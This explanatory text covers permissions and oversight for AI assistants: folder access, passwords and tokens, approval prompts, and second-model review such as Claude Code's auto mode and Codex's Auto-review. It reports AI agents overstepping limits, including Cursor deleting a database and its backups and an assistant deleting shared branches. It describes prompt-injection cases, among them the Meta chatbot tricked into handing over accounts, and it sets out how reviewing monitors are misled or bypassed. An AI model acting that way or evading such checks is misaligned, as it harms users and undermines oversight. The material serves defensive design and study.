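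In October 2025 Microsoft announced that Copilot Actions would have access to some personal folders, such as Documents and Pictures, during testing. The earliest version of its support article stated that assistants "typically get access to known folders or specific shared folders" and did not mention asking the user first. By mid-November, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) had reported that turning on the feature gave assistants read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. To keep an assistant out of these folders, users had to turn the feature off.

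PC Gamer complained about "letting the bots rummage through some of your files". Windows Latest pointed out that Microsoft was opening these folders while warning users about model errors and prompt injection. Someone who turned on the feature to sort holiday photos would also have given it access to the tax papers in Documents, without being asked about them.

On December 5, after Windows Latest asked for a statement, Microsoft revised the article. In newer test versions of Windows, an assistant can't open the six folders by default, and Windows asks the user for consent. Each assistant has its own settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. The pop-up Windows Latest saw offered "Not now" instead of "Never allow".

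Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) confirmed that users still had to give an assistant access to all six folders or none. Its writer wanted to give two research assistants permanent access to Documents while making Copilot ask each time for any folder, but could not. None of the three choices allowed an assistant to read files without also being able to change them, although a search only needs to read files. A user could attach a single file or folder to a Copilot Actions task, as Microsoft (2025) explained when testing began, but had to know where it was.

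All-or-nothing access is useful because people often ask for a search when they don't know where a file is. In the October 2026 demonstration, Mynavi News reported, Copilot found the executive's tax documents in Downloads, Documents and Pictures. If the executive had given it access only to Documents, the accountant would have received an incomplete set. A designer could let the assistant search file names in all six folders and ask before opening the files it finds. The user would then judge a short list of documents, which is easier than judging a folder of ten years of papers.

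In October 2026, Microsoft announced switches that will let users allow Copilot to read without allowing it to act. As Infobae describes them, the switches still don't let users set access separately for each folder. Microsoft expected them to reach Copilot+ PCs over the following months, though Mynavi News notes that availability may depend on region and hardware.

Folder permissions protect data only if the assistant has no other way to see it. Reuters worked with Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. An iPhone blocked the same requests. The Android and Mac workarounds resemble the shell loophole in coding assistants. Users had granted these permissions, but probably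 not with private messages in mind.

Apple has since sharply restricted the use of those disability tools on Macs and added permissions meant for assistants. It also plans stricter controls on full disk access, which lets a program open every file on a Mac. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) explains that this permission suited programs such as backup software, which would copy a love letter without interpreting it, whereas an assistant can interpret the letter and act on its contents. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app makers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to assistants and the operating system to enforce this.

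### Predicting what people would share

Asking permission to use every document and piece of data would exhaust most users. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could learn a person's preferences and answer these requests for them.

The researchers recruited 205 American adults online, two of whom they later excluded, and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant decided on 20 requests, such as whether the assistant could give a tax tool their Social Security number, and could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once, or never share. In five of the requests, the researchers included data that the task didn't need, and they warned participants that this might happen.

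On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests but only 22.2% in finance requests. Choices also varied widely within a subject. For travel, participants chose "always share" 50.8% of the time for a weather tool but 17.8% of the time for a cloud drive, because the drive held passport scans and visas. A single rule for travel would therefore suit few people. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who used AI more chose it more often.

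Believing that the task needed the data also made people much more likely to share it. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. Only 3% of participants never shared more than the task required. A prompt that explains why the assistant requests data could help people decide whether to share it, but a dishonest tool could exploit the same prompt by claiming to need a passport number.

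Mistakes by the assistant made people more careful. For ordinary requests, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% for requests with unnecessary data. Participants saw fewer requests with unnecessary data, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share", which may explain part of the difference. But having fewer chances can't explain why more people chose "never share" at least once for those requests.

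To predict the answers, the researchers gave a language model a person's earlier choices and some facts about them, such as age and trust in AI. They combined this with a method, also used to recommend films, that looks for other people with similar choices. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time. Approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, since people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. Without any earlier choices from the person, the system was right 66.9% of the time, less often than approving everything. Earlier choices on one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%.

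The system's average accuracy doesn't show its most serious errors, which were approvals of requests that people had refused. It approved 15.2% of those requests. When the researchers let it answer only if its confidence was very high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. It was most accurate where mistakes matter least, predicting every decision about hobbies correctly but only 59.1% of those about payment details, where it mostly refused to share data that people were willing to share.

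The test also left out all answers that applied only once, which made up more than half of the total, so the system never had to recognise when people wanted the assistant to ask again. The scenarios were imaginary, so participants weren't risking real personal details such as their passport numbers. Wu and colleagues present the system as a first attempt and expect that any finished version would still have to consult the user when unsure. General privacy rules are unlikely to resolve that uncertainty. Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, found that telling a model to follow such rules fails to capture what individual users want.

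### Why a password outranks most operations

An assistant that signs in with a password can do everything the account allows. In a shop, it can look at past orders, change the delivery address and buy a television. A designer should therefore score a sign-in by the most harmful action the account allows, unless a later check will block that action. The password itself is more dangerous than a signed-in browser window, because a thief can use it from anywhere, at any time, and on every other site where the user has the same password.

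Being able to read a user's email can be nearly as powerful as having the passwords to several of their other accounts, because many services send password reset links and one-time codes by email. An attacker who controls an assistant through prompt injection could request a password reset at a shop where the user has an account and have the assistant pass on the link. Read-only access to email should therefore have controls almost as strict as those for passwords.

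The takeovers of Instagram accounts in 2026 show why it matters who receives such a code. Instructions for tricking Meta's support assistant began to spread on Telegram on May 31, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the victim's home town, requested a password reset, and asked the assistant in a chat to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password, even though it proved only that the attacker could read their own email.

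Hackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior figure in the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also names the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim. *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026) reports that Meta later told the state of Maine that hackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts, and that Meta blamed a bug. The hackers said the trick failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent by text message.

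Willison (2026) blames the design, because Meta had given a chatbot the power to bypass the entire account recovery process. A model that was harder to fool would have helped, but changing the tool is more reliable. For example, the tool could require a code sent to the old email address before adding a new one. That would shut out people who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among those who most need account recovery. For them, Meta could announce the change to every known address and phone number, then wait a few days before making it to give the real owner time to object. Instagram users already complained that recovering an account took weeks, which is presumably why Meta wanted an assistant to do it quickly.

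### Keeping the password from the model

The simplest protection is for the user to take over and type the password, which Gemini in Chrome and Copilot's workspace in Windows allow. But once the user signs in and hands back control, the assistant can do whatever the account allows.

Handing the payment step to the user works better, because the final click is the harmful step. If only the user can make that click, the assistant can't buy anything by itself, though the user still has to notice mistakes, such as a ticket for the wrong day.

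A user who takes over may also type the password into the wrong page. If a prompt injection has led the assistant to a copy of the bank's website, the thief gets the password. A password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in, offers some protection because it normally compares the page's address with the saved one and won't fill in a password on a copy.

Password managers can also sign in for an assistant. In October 2026, the password manager company 1Password announced a product that it says will give personal assistants access without giving them passwords (*Introducing 1Password for AI Agents*). With this kind of product, the assistant requests a sign-in and the password manager puts the password directly into the page. The model is told only whether the sign-in worked, as long as the software also keeps the filled-in page out of the screenshots and page text sent to the model.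 An assistant with access to the user's files may also find passwords in them. According to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025), limiting assistants to six folders should keep them out of the places where Windows programs store credentials, but many people keep a list of passwords in Documents.

An access token can limit what an assistant does after the sign-in, which a handover or a password manager cannot do. The token is a string of characters that a service issues to let a program do certain things in an account, often for a limited time. For example, a token might let an assistant read a calendar until Friday but not change the calendar or the password. The user can cancel it without affecting any other program. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for this kind of permission once, when the user connects the account, although they think advance permission does not suit most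 of what an assistant does.

Microsoft wants the privileges of assistants on Windows to be "granular, specific and time bound", but its "always allow" option for six folders doesn't meet that standard. Limiting an assistant's access also depends on services offering suitable tokens. Many shops offer none to ordinary customers, and a token that covers a whole mailbox also gives access to the password reset links in it.

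What a token permits usually matters more than how long it lasts. A short lifetime helps when a thief finds an old token, but an assistant can do a lot of damage before its token expires. At PocketOS, Cursor deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A token that expired after an hour would not have prevented that, but one without permission to delete storage volumes would have.

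## Asking the user for approval

Limiting an assistant's permissions prevents some harm, but many operations, such as emailing a contract to a client, are neither safe enough to run freely nor dangerous enough to forbid. Most products show the user an approval prompt before running these operations.

The case for prompts rests on four assumptions:

1. The user sees the request.
2. The user understands what the operation will do.
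3. The user knows whether they wanted that.
4. The user refuses if they didn't.

An approval prompt prevents harm only when all four assumptions hold, so small weaknesses compound. If each assumption holds 80% of the time when the ones before it do, users stop 0.8⁴, or 41%, of harmful operations. At 61% each, they stop about 14%, which is close to the share Anthropic measured in 2026.

### Fake prompts in Windows

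Windows Vista required the user to approve anything that needed administrator rights, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. Approval requests appeared on a protected screen, to keep malicious software from imitating them.

Users mostly approved prompts anyway. Motiee's *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* studied 45 people who used Vista or Windows 7 and found that 69% did not use the prompts and respond to them correctly. Felt and colleagues cite Motiee's 2010 research, in which 95% of participants consented to fake prompts.

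Microsoft's data looked similar. Fathi reported in *User Account Control* that people who ran their own computers approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. So the first two assumptions were already failing before users had to judge a request.

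Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, worried that people were answering prompts out of habit, and planned fewer and clearer ones. When new designs showed where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher, 83% of participants could explain the prompt. That is a big improvement in understanding, but it is easier to explain a prompt than to refuse a program you want to install.

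The Vista prompts had one benefit even when nobody read them. Software makers disliked having their programs interrupt customers, so many rewrote them to work without administrator rights. The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%, though Fathi noted that people also install less software as a computer gets older. Prompts might similarly lead the makers of AI assistants to build narrower tools, but they might also lead them to take the easier option of removing the prompts.

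### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of approval prompts for programming assistants. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

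Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the dangerous command. A reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared these results with data from ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. The 97% alone reveals little about how carefully users review prompts, because most commands are harmless and a very careful user might approve just as many. The comparison with plans is more informative, since it suggests that people do push back when a question seems worth their time. But users may reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way, so the gap partly reflects taste.

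The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted. Somebody with a month of work at risk would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also had a motive to choose a test that prompts would fail, because it used the study to justify a product change, publishing it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss 59%.

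The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many prompts, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already formed the habit over years of clicking through cookie notices and installers. If so, a short break or a new session would do little to restore their attention.

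### Where the assumptions fail

Anthropic's test counts the misses but doesn't show which assumption broke down. Other evidence gives some idea.

Many users have turned off some or all requests for approval. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Users also overlook warnings that do appear. In a 2012 study, Felt and colleagues found that 42% of participants had never noticed Android's permission warnings.

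Users who do see a request may not be able to tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but doesn't show the script that will run. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that most approval prompts show the raw command on one line. Some show even less, asking only whether to allow the action. The fullest displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, are used for kinds of approval that are much less common.

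A plain-language description can also be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial assistants. The most common error was a mismatch between the step an assistant listed and the step it took. In one travel booking, the assistant listed "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A user who approved that step from its description would have approved the wrong date.

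The third assumption, that users know what they wanted, fails when they never decided. In the same study, an assistant sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants couldn't say whether that was a mistake. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to separate what an assistant may technically do from what the user meant it to do. That would help when the user has given a clear instruction, but nobody had told this assistant how much extra to pay for better transport links.

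Finally, a user may have doubts and still approve. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied checked less carefully when they trusted the assistant or were short of time. Refusing can also halt the task for an uncertain benefit, and the assistant may then look for another way to the same result. A user who rejects one deletion command might mean "not that command" or "don't delete anything", and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues suggest offering a separate option for each.

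### A prompt that shows the consequence

Defenders of approval prompts can reply that most of these failures come from bad prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better prompt helps.

In the main example, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The assistant then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the user has allowed the mail tool, and the file name is ordinary. A user could read every word of the request and reasonably approve it, because it doesn't show that the assistant copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

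The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
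| Full log | The user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked history | The same facts as the full log, with the relevant steps joined in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The same screen shows the user's words, "summary totals only", but doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the user has to compare the two.

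Participants with the linked history approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those with the plain prompt. Their refusal rate for legitimate requests was only about 6 percentage points higher, so general suspicion can't explain the improvement. However, they took about twice as long over each decision and rated the work as considerably more demanding.

Most of the gain came from showing more information, and it is uncertain whether arranging it well adds anything. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked history reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With 20 people per screen, the study was unlikely to give a clearer answer. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the linked history did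 no better than the log, and each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

These catch rates would probably fall in daily use. Even with the plain prompt, participants here refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks differed, but unsafe requests were also more frequent here. Someone who finds a problem in every second request keeps looking for more, while someone who has approved 300 harmless requests has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Hossain and colleagues make the same point and recommend testing their screen with rarer violations.

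The linked history also depends on software that tracks where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block operations on its own, one assistant carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and still completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. This weakens the case for asking the user. If the software can detect that `report.csv` contains what the user said not to send, it can stop the email without relying on the user to notice. Hossain and colleagues suggest consulting people mainly where the record is incomplete, since that is where their judgement helps.

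### Checking during a long task

Even a good approval prompt can come at a bad time. In Microsoft's demonstration with the tax documents, Copilot asked only after it had found, renamed and compressed the files. Checking every step would catch mistakes sooner but might take longer than doing the work by hand. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to find which steps are best to check.

It is based on how the study's eight participants dealt with errors. They looked at the finished result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. Then they told the assistant how to correct the mistake and waited while it redid everything from there. When people check later, they have more steps to search and the assistant has more to redo.

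The model's inputs are the assistant's chance of getting each step right and the time the user takes to check and search. In a shopping task of eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, the chance of getting them all right is 0.875⁸, or 34%, so an assistant that asked only at the end would usually have work to redo. For each point where the assistant could next stop, the model adds the time for the check, the expected time to find and repair any mistake, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It starts from the last step and works backwards, each time keeping the choice with the shortest expected total time.

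The resulting schedule has more checks where mistakes are likely. In one example, the last two of five steps each have an 85% chance of success, and the assistant can do both before asking again. If each had a 70% chance, a check between them would be more likely.

In a test of the schedule, 48 people worked with a simulated assistant that made mistakes at fixed points. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the intermediate checks. Almost all of the time saved came from tasks with early mistakes, which the checks shortened by about 29%. When the mistake came near the end, the checks made the task 4.5% longer.

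Zhou's model counts only the user's time and assumes that the assistant can redo any step. An assistant can replace the wrong printer paper in an online basket, but it can't take back an email it has sent. The researchers therefore suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the assistant is.

The simulated assistant was also less reliable than the best current ones. If each step in the shopping task had a 99% chance of success, the whole task would succeed 92% of the time, and a schedule designed to save time would contain few checks. The remaining mistakes could still cause serious harm.

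### When asking pays

A designer deciding whether to show a prompt needs to count that harm as well as the time. Let *p* be the chance that an operation causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of harmful operations that the user catches, and *c* the burden of the interruption.

Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user catches a share *d* of the harm, which leaves *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the interruption costs *c*. Asking is cheaper overall when

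*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a mistake costs $5,000 and an interruption costs $0.20, or about 16 seconds of someone's time at $45 an hour. If users catch 13.6% of harmful operations, asking for approval is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.029%, or about 1 in 3,400. If they catch only 5%, the threshold rises to 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. For a $50 mistake, the thresholds are a hundred times higher, at 2.9% and 8%, so most small operations should run without a prompt. These values are illustrative, but they show that a prompt can be worthwhile even if users are inattentive, when the possible loss is large.

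An approval prompt can be worth its cost and still offer poor protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assistant will reformat the wrong drive, and the files on it are worth $5,000. The expected loss is $50. A prompt that catches 13.6% of such mistakes saves $6.80 for 20 cents, but leaves $43.20 of the expected loss in place. It would be a serious mistake for a vendor to justify the prompt by its return and then skip checking for a backup because the user had already approved.

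The same arithmetic can help choose between prompts. Hossain's participants took 16.9 seconds longer with the linked history than with the plain prompt, which costs about $0.21 at the same wage, and they caught about 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. If those rates held in ordinary use, the linked history would be worth the extra time when the chance of harm was above about 0.014% for a $5,000 mistake, or 1.4% for a $50 mistake. It therefore suits a contract or a bank transfer much better than a change to a shopping list. Its true cost is somewhat higher, because *c* should also include the trouble caused when users refuse operations they wanted.

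*p* is the hardest number to supply because likelihood has the least evidence behind it of the five measures. Some losses also have no sensible price, such as losing the only photographs of somebody who has died. A designer can still use the formula in reverse, by working out how unlikely a mistake would have to be to justify acting without asking the user, and then considering whether anyone could honestly promise that mistakes are that unlikely.

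### Fewer prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, but the user's attention is shared among all of them. If an extra prompt makes the user less careful with the others, the harm that the user then fails to catch is a downside of adding that prompt.

Suppose an assistant performs ten risky operations in a session, each with a 0.1% chance of a $5,000 loss, for a total expected loss of $50. If it asks for approval before each one and users catch 17% of the mistakes, the prompts save $8.50 and cost $2 in time. The designer then adds prompts for 50 minor operations, each with a 0.1% chance of a $20 loss, and the catch rate falls to 5% for everything. The added prompts leave the user less safe, because the original ones now save only $2.50 and the new ones save five cents in total. Answering all 60 takes $12 of the user's time.

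Whether attention really falls this much is uncertain, given the weaknesses of the comparison between early and late prompts. But vendors already act as if it does. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 products they surveyed ask for approval while a task is running, and that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. They describe several ways in which products or researchers have cut the number:

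| Method | When the user has to decide | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | The first time, for each kind of operation | Every click widens what runs unseen |
| Sandbox | When an operation would cross the boundary | It protects only if someone has set it up correctly |
| Plan approval | Once, before the work starts | The user doesn't see the individual steps |
| Session-wide approval | Once per session | Later operations may be nothing like the first |
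| Full auto-run | Never | The user can't stop anything in advance |
| Risk screening | When the software estimates that the risk is high | The estimate can be wrong |

A sandbox fits the formula best, because it lowers the possible loss from operations that no longer need a prompt. Anthropic has reported that its sandbox reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight, mostly for operations that reach outside the sandbox. Always-allow buttons and session-wide approval also save time, but they don't reduce the possible loss.

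Risk screening could in principle take up less of the user's attention and still catch the dangerous cases. Wang and colleagues cite a research system, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% of useful work. None of the products they surveyed used such screening as of April 2026, but auto mode in Claude Code now does something similar with a reviewing model.

An always-allow button is a poor way to learn what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If somebody approves ten file edits in a row and the software then offers to stop asking about edits, they may accept because they are tired, and that creates a permanent rule. The offer would be safer on another day, with a list of the ten edits.

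Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't guarantee that they will read the remaining ones. Yan had 113 people without programming backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused every action. Others set rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the second group. Of the 148 overreaching actions that got through in that group, participants had personally approved 133.

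The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so Yan's result doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless. It does count against the idea that fatigue is the main problem, since even 18 prompts are far fewer than a programmer may see in a day. An overreaching action often looks helpful, so even a person who isn't tired may approve it.

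## Having a second model review each operation

The same operation can be routine after one request and a serious mistake after another. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches, some on their own computers and some on a server they share with colleagues. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an assistant to "clean up old branches". The assistant listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those branches.

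The threat level therefore depends on the request as well as the operation. The user's account permitted the deletion, but the task may not have required it, because deleting the old copies on the user's own machine would also count as cleaning up. The user may not have wanted it either, especially if a colleague was still working on one of the branches. Permissions show only what the account can do, so a gate has to consider the conversation to judge what the task needs and what the user would want.

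An approval prompt relies on the user to spot overreach, but users often approve it because it looks helpful. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks for overreach instead. Its instructions are to treat anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a fix.

Permission also has to be specific. According to Anthropic's current documentation, telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough. A force push overwrites a branch's shared history, so the user also has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers one operation. But after the user says "don't push", the reviewing model blocks every push until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the reason for it has passed. The restriction exists only as text in the conversation, so compaction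 can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

Auto mode will usually allow an operation that the user has spelled out. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for assistants, instructed Claude to make particular tool calls to see whether auto mode would allow them. Auto mode allowed only some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, the background text that a developer supplies, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. Users want this most of the time, but it means that, apart from the fixed ban on sending out code or secrets, the review offers little protection to someone who has pasted in a stranger's harmful prompt.

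### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each tool call through these steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. If the tool can't change anything, as with a file search, the call runs. Calls that match the user's own narrow rules are also settled here.
2. If the call edits a file inside the project folder, it runs, because programmers can inspect and reverse such edits through version control.
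3. Anything else, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to a quick filter. The reviewing model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter would block the call, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

Most calls pass the quick filter, so the slower check rarely runs. Anthropic has since added a prompt to the first step. The first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project folder, the user has to decide whether to allow it.

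The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the assistant's tool calls. The software removes the assistant's explanations because the assistant could use them to persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. It also removes tool results, because prompt injections arrive in them. If a web page contains instructions for Claude to send a file of passwords to some address, the reviewing model never reads the page, but it can still see a transfer that the user didn't ask for. A separate filter scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

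Removing the explanations and results also removes evidence the reviewing model could use. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewing model can't tell whether Claude found that name in a list or made it up. When Anthropic put the text back, though, the reviewing model got worse at spotting overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous operations, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

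In March 2026 the model had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as mass deletion of cloud storage.
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logs or changing the assistant's own permissions.
- **Crossing trust boundaries**, such as running a stranger's code or hunting for usable credentials.
- **Bypassing review or affecting others**, such as releasing software to customers or changing jobs the assistant didn't create.

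The list has since grown much longer. One newer rule blocks the forced deletion of a whole folder if the command identifies it by a placeholder whose value the reviewing model can't see. Claude can get past the block by writing out the full path, which at least shows what it is about to delete.

When a call is blocked, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic intended this limit to stop an assistant that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. In March, a session with no user present ended when it reached the limit. Now Claude continues without running the blocked call, so the limit no longer stops unattended sessions.

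### The results from March 2026

Anthropic first tested the review on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The overreach cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the operation or somebody had flagged it afterwards. A third test used 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operations blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
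| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine operations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised, which fixed rules can't judge either. It took one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic describes this as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking what it covers. Changing the model's instructions hasn't fixed the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

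Suppose an assistant carries out 10,000 operations, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, auto mode catches about 8 of the dangerous ones, misses about 2, and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the model wrongly blocks only one harmless operation in 250. The figure of 10 is an assumption, since Anthropic hasn't published how often dangerous operations occur. If they are rarer, an even larger share of the blocks will be wrong.

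The quick filter alone would miss fewer than one of the 10 dangerous operations but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower check prevents about 810 of those false blocks but lets through one more dangerous operation. If that operation costs $5,000, the slower check is worth adding only if each false block costs more than about $6. A single retry costs far less. But if the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of operations, a session would reach its twentieth block after about 235 operations, and the user would go back to clicking through permission prompts, which users do badly.

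Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every command carefully, but it is a large improvement for people who had turned permission prompts off.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and Auto-review reviews only requests to go outside it, such as a blocked network connection or an edit to a file in another folder.

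*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 operations inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and asked the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720.

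OpenAI also tested the reviewing model on requests that users had approved, and the model approved 99.1% of them. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve. The test doesn't measure safety, because a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

On invented cases, the reviewing model refused 90.3% of the overreach and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. The second figure falls to 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of those misses were not very serious and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the model. That may be right, but users of these assistants complain about deletion more often than any other harm except overwriting.

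The two companies made different choices about what the reviewing model should know:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Operations reviewed | Most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tools that need approval |
| Tool results | Removed | Included |
| Assistant's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Assistant's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
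| Return to the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore check whether job "abc123" exists and who owns it. But this ability also means that a prompt injection in a file can reach the reviewing model as well as the assistant. OpenAI found in its own tests that people and AI attackers could mislead the reviewing model into approving commands. It also warns against relying on Auto-review to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do the damage inside the sandbox.

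### The evidence from August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published several more tests. It chose them itself, and all of them favoured the change.

In the study of 1,053 testers, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, about 5%, so having a tester check those commands would have added almost nothing. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and it was clear what the user had authorised. Uncertainty about what the user had authorised caused most of the misses in March.

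Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. By that grading, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

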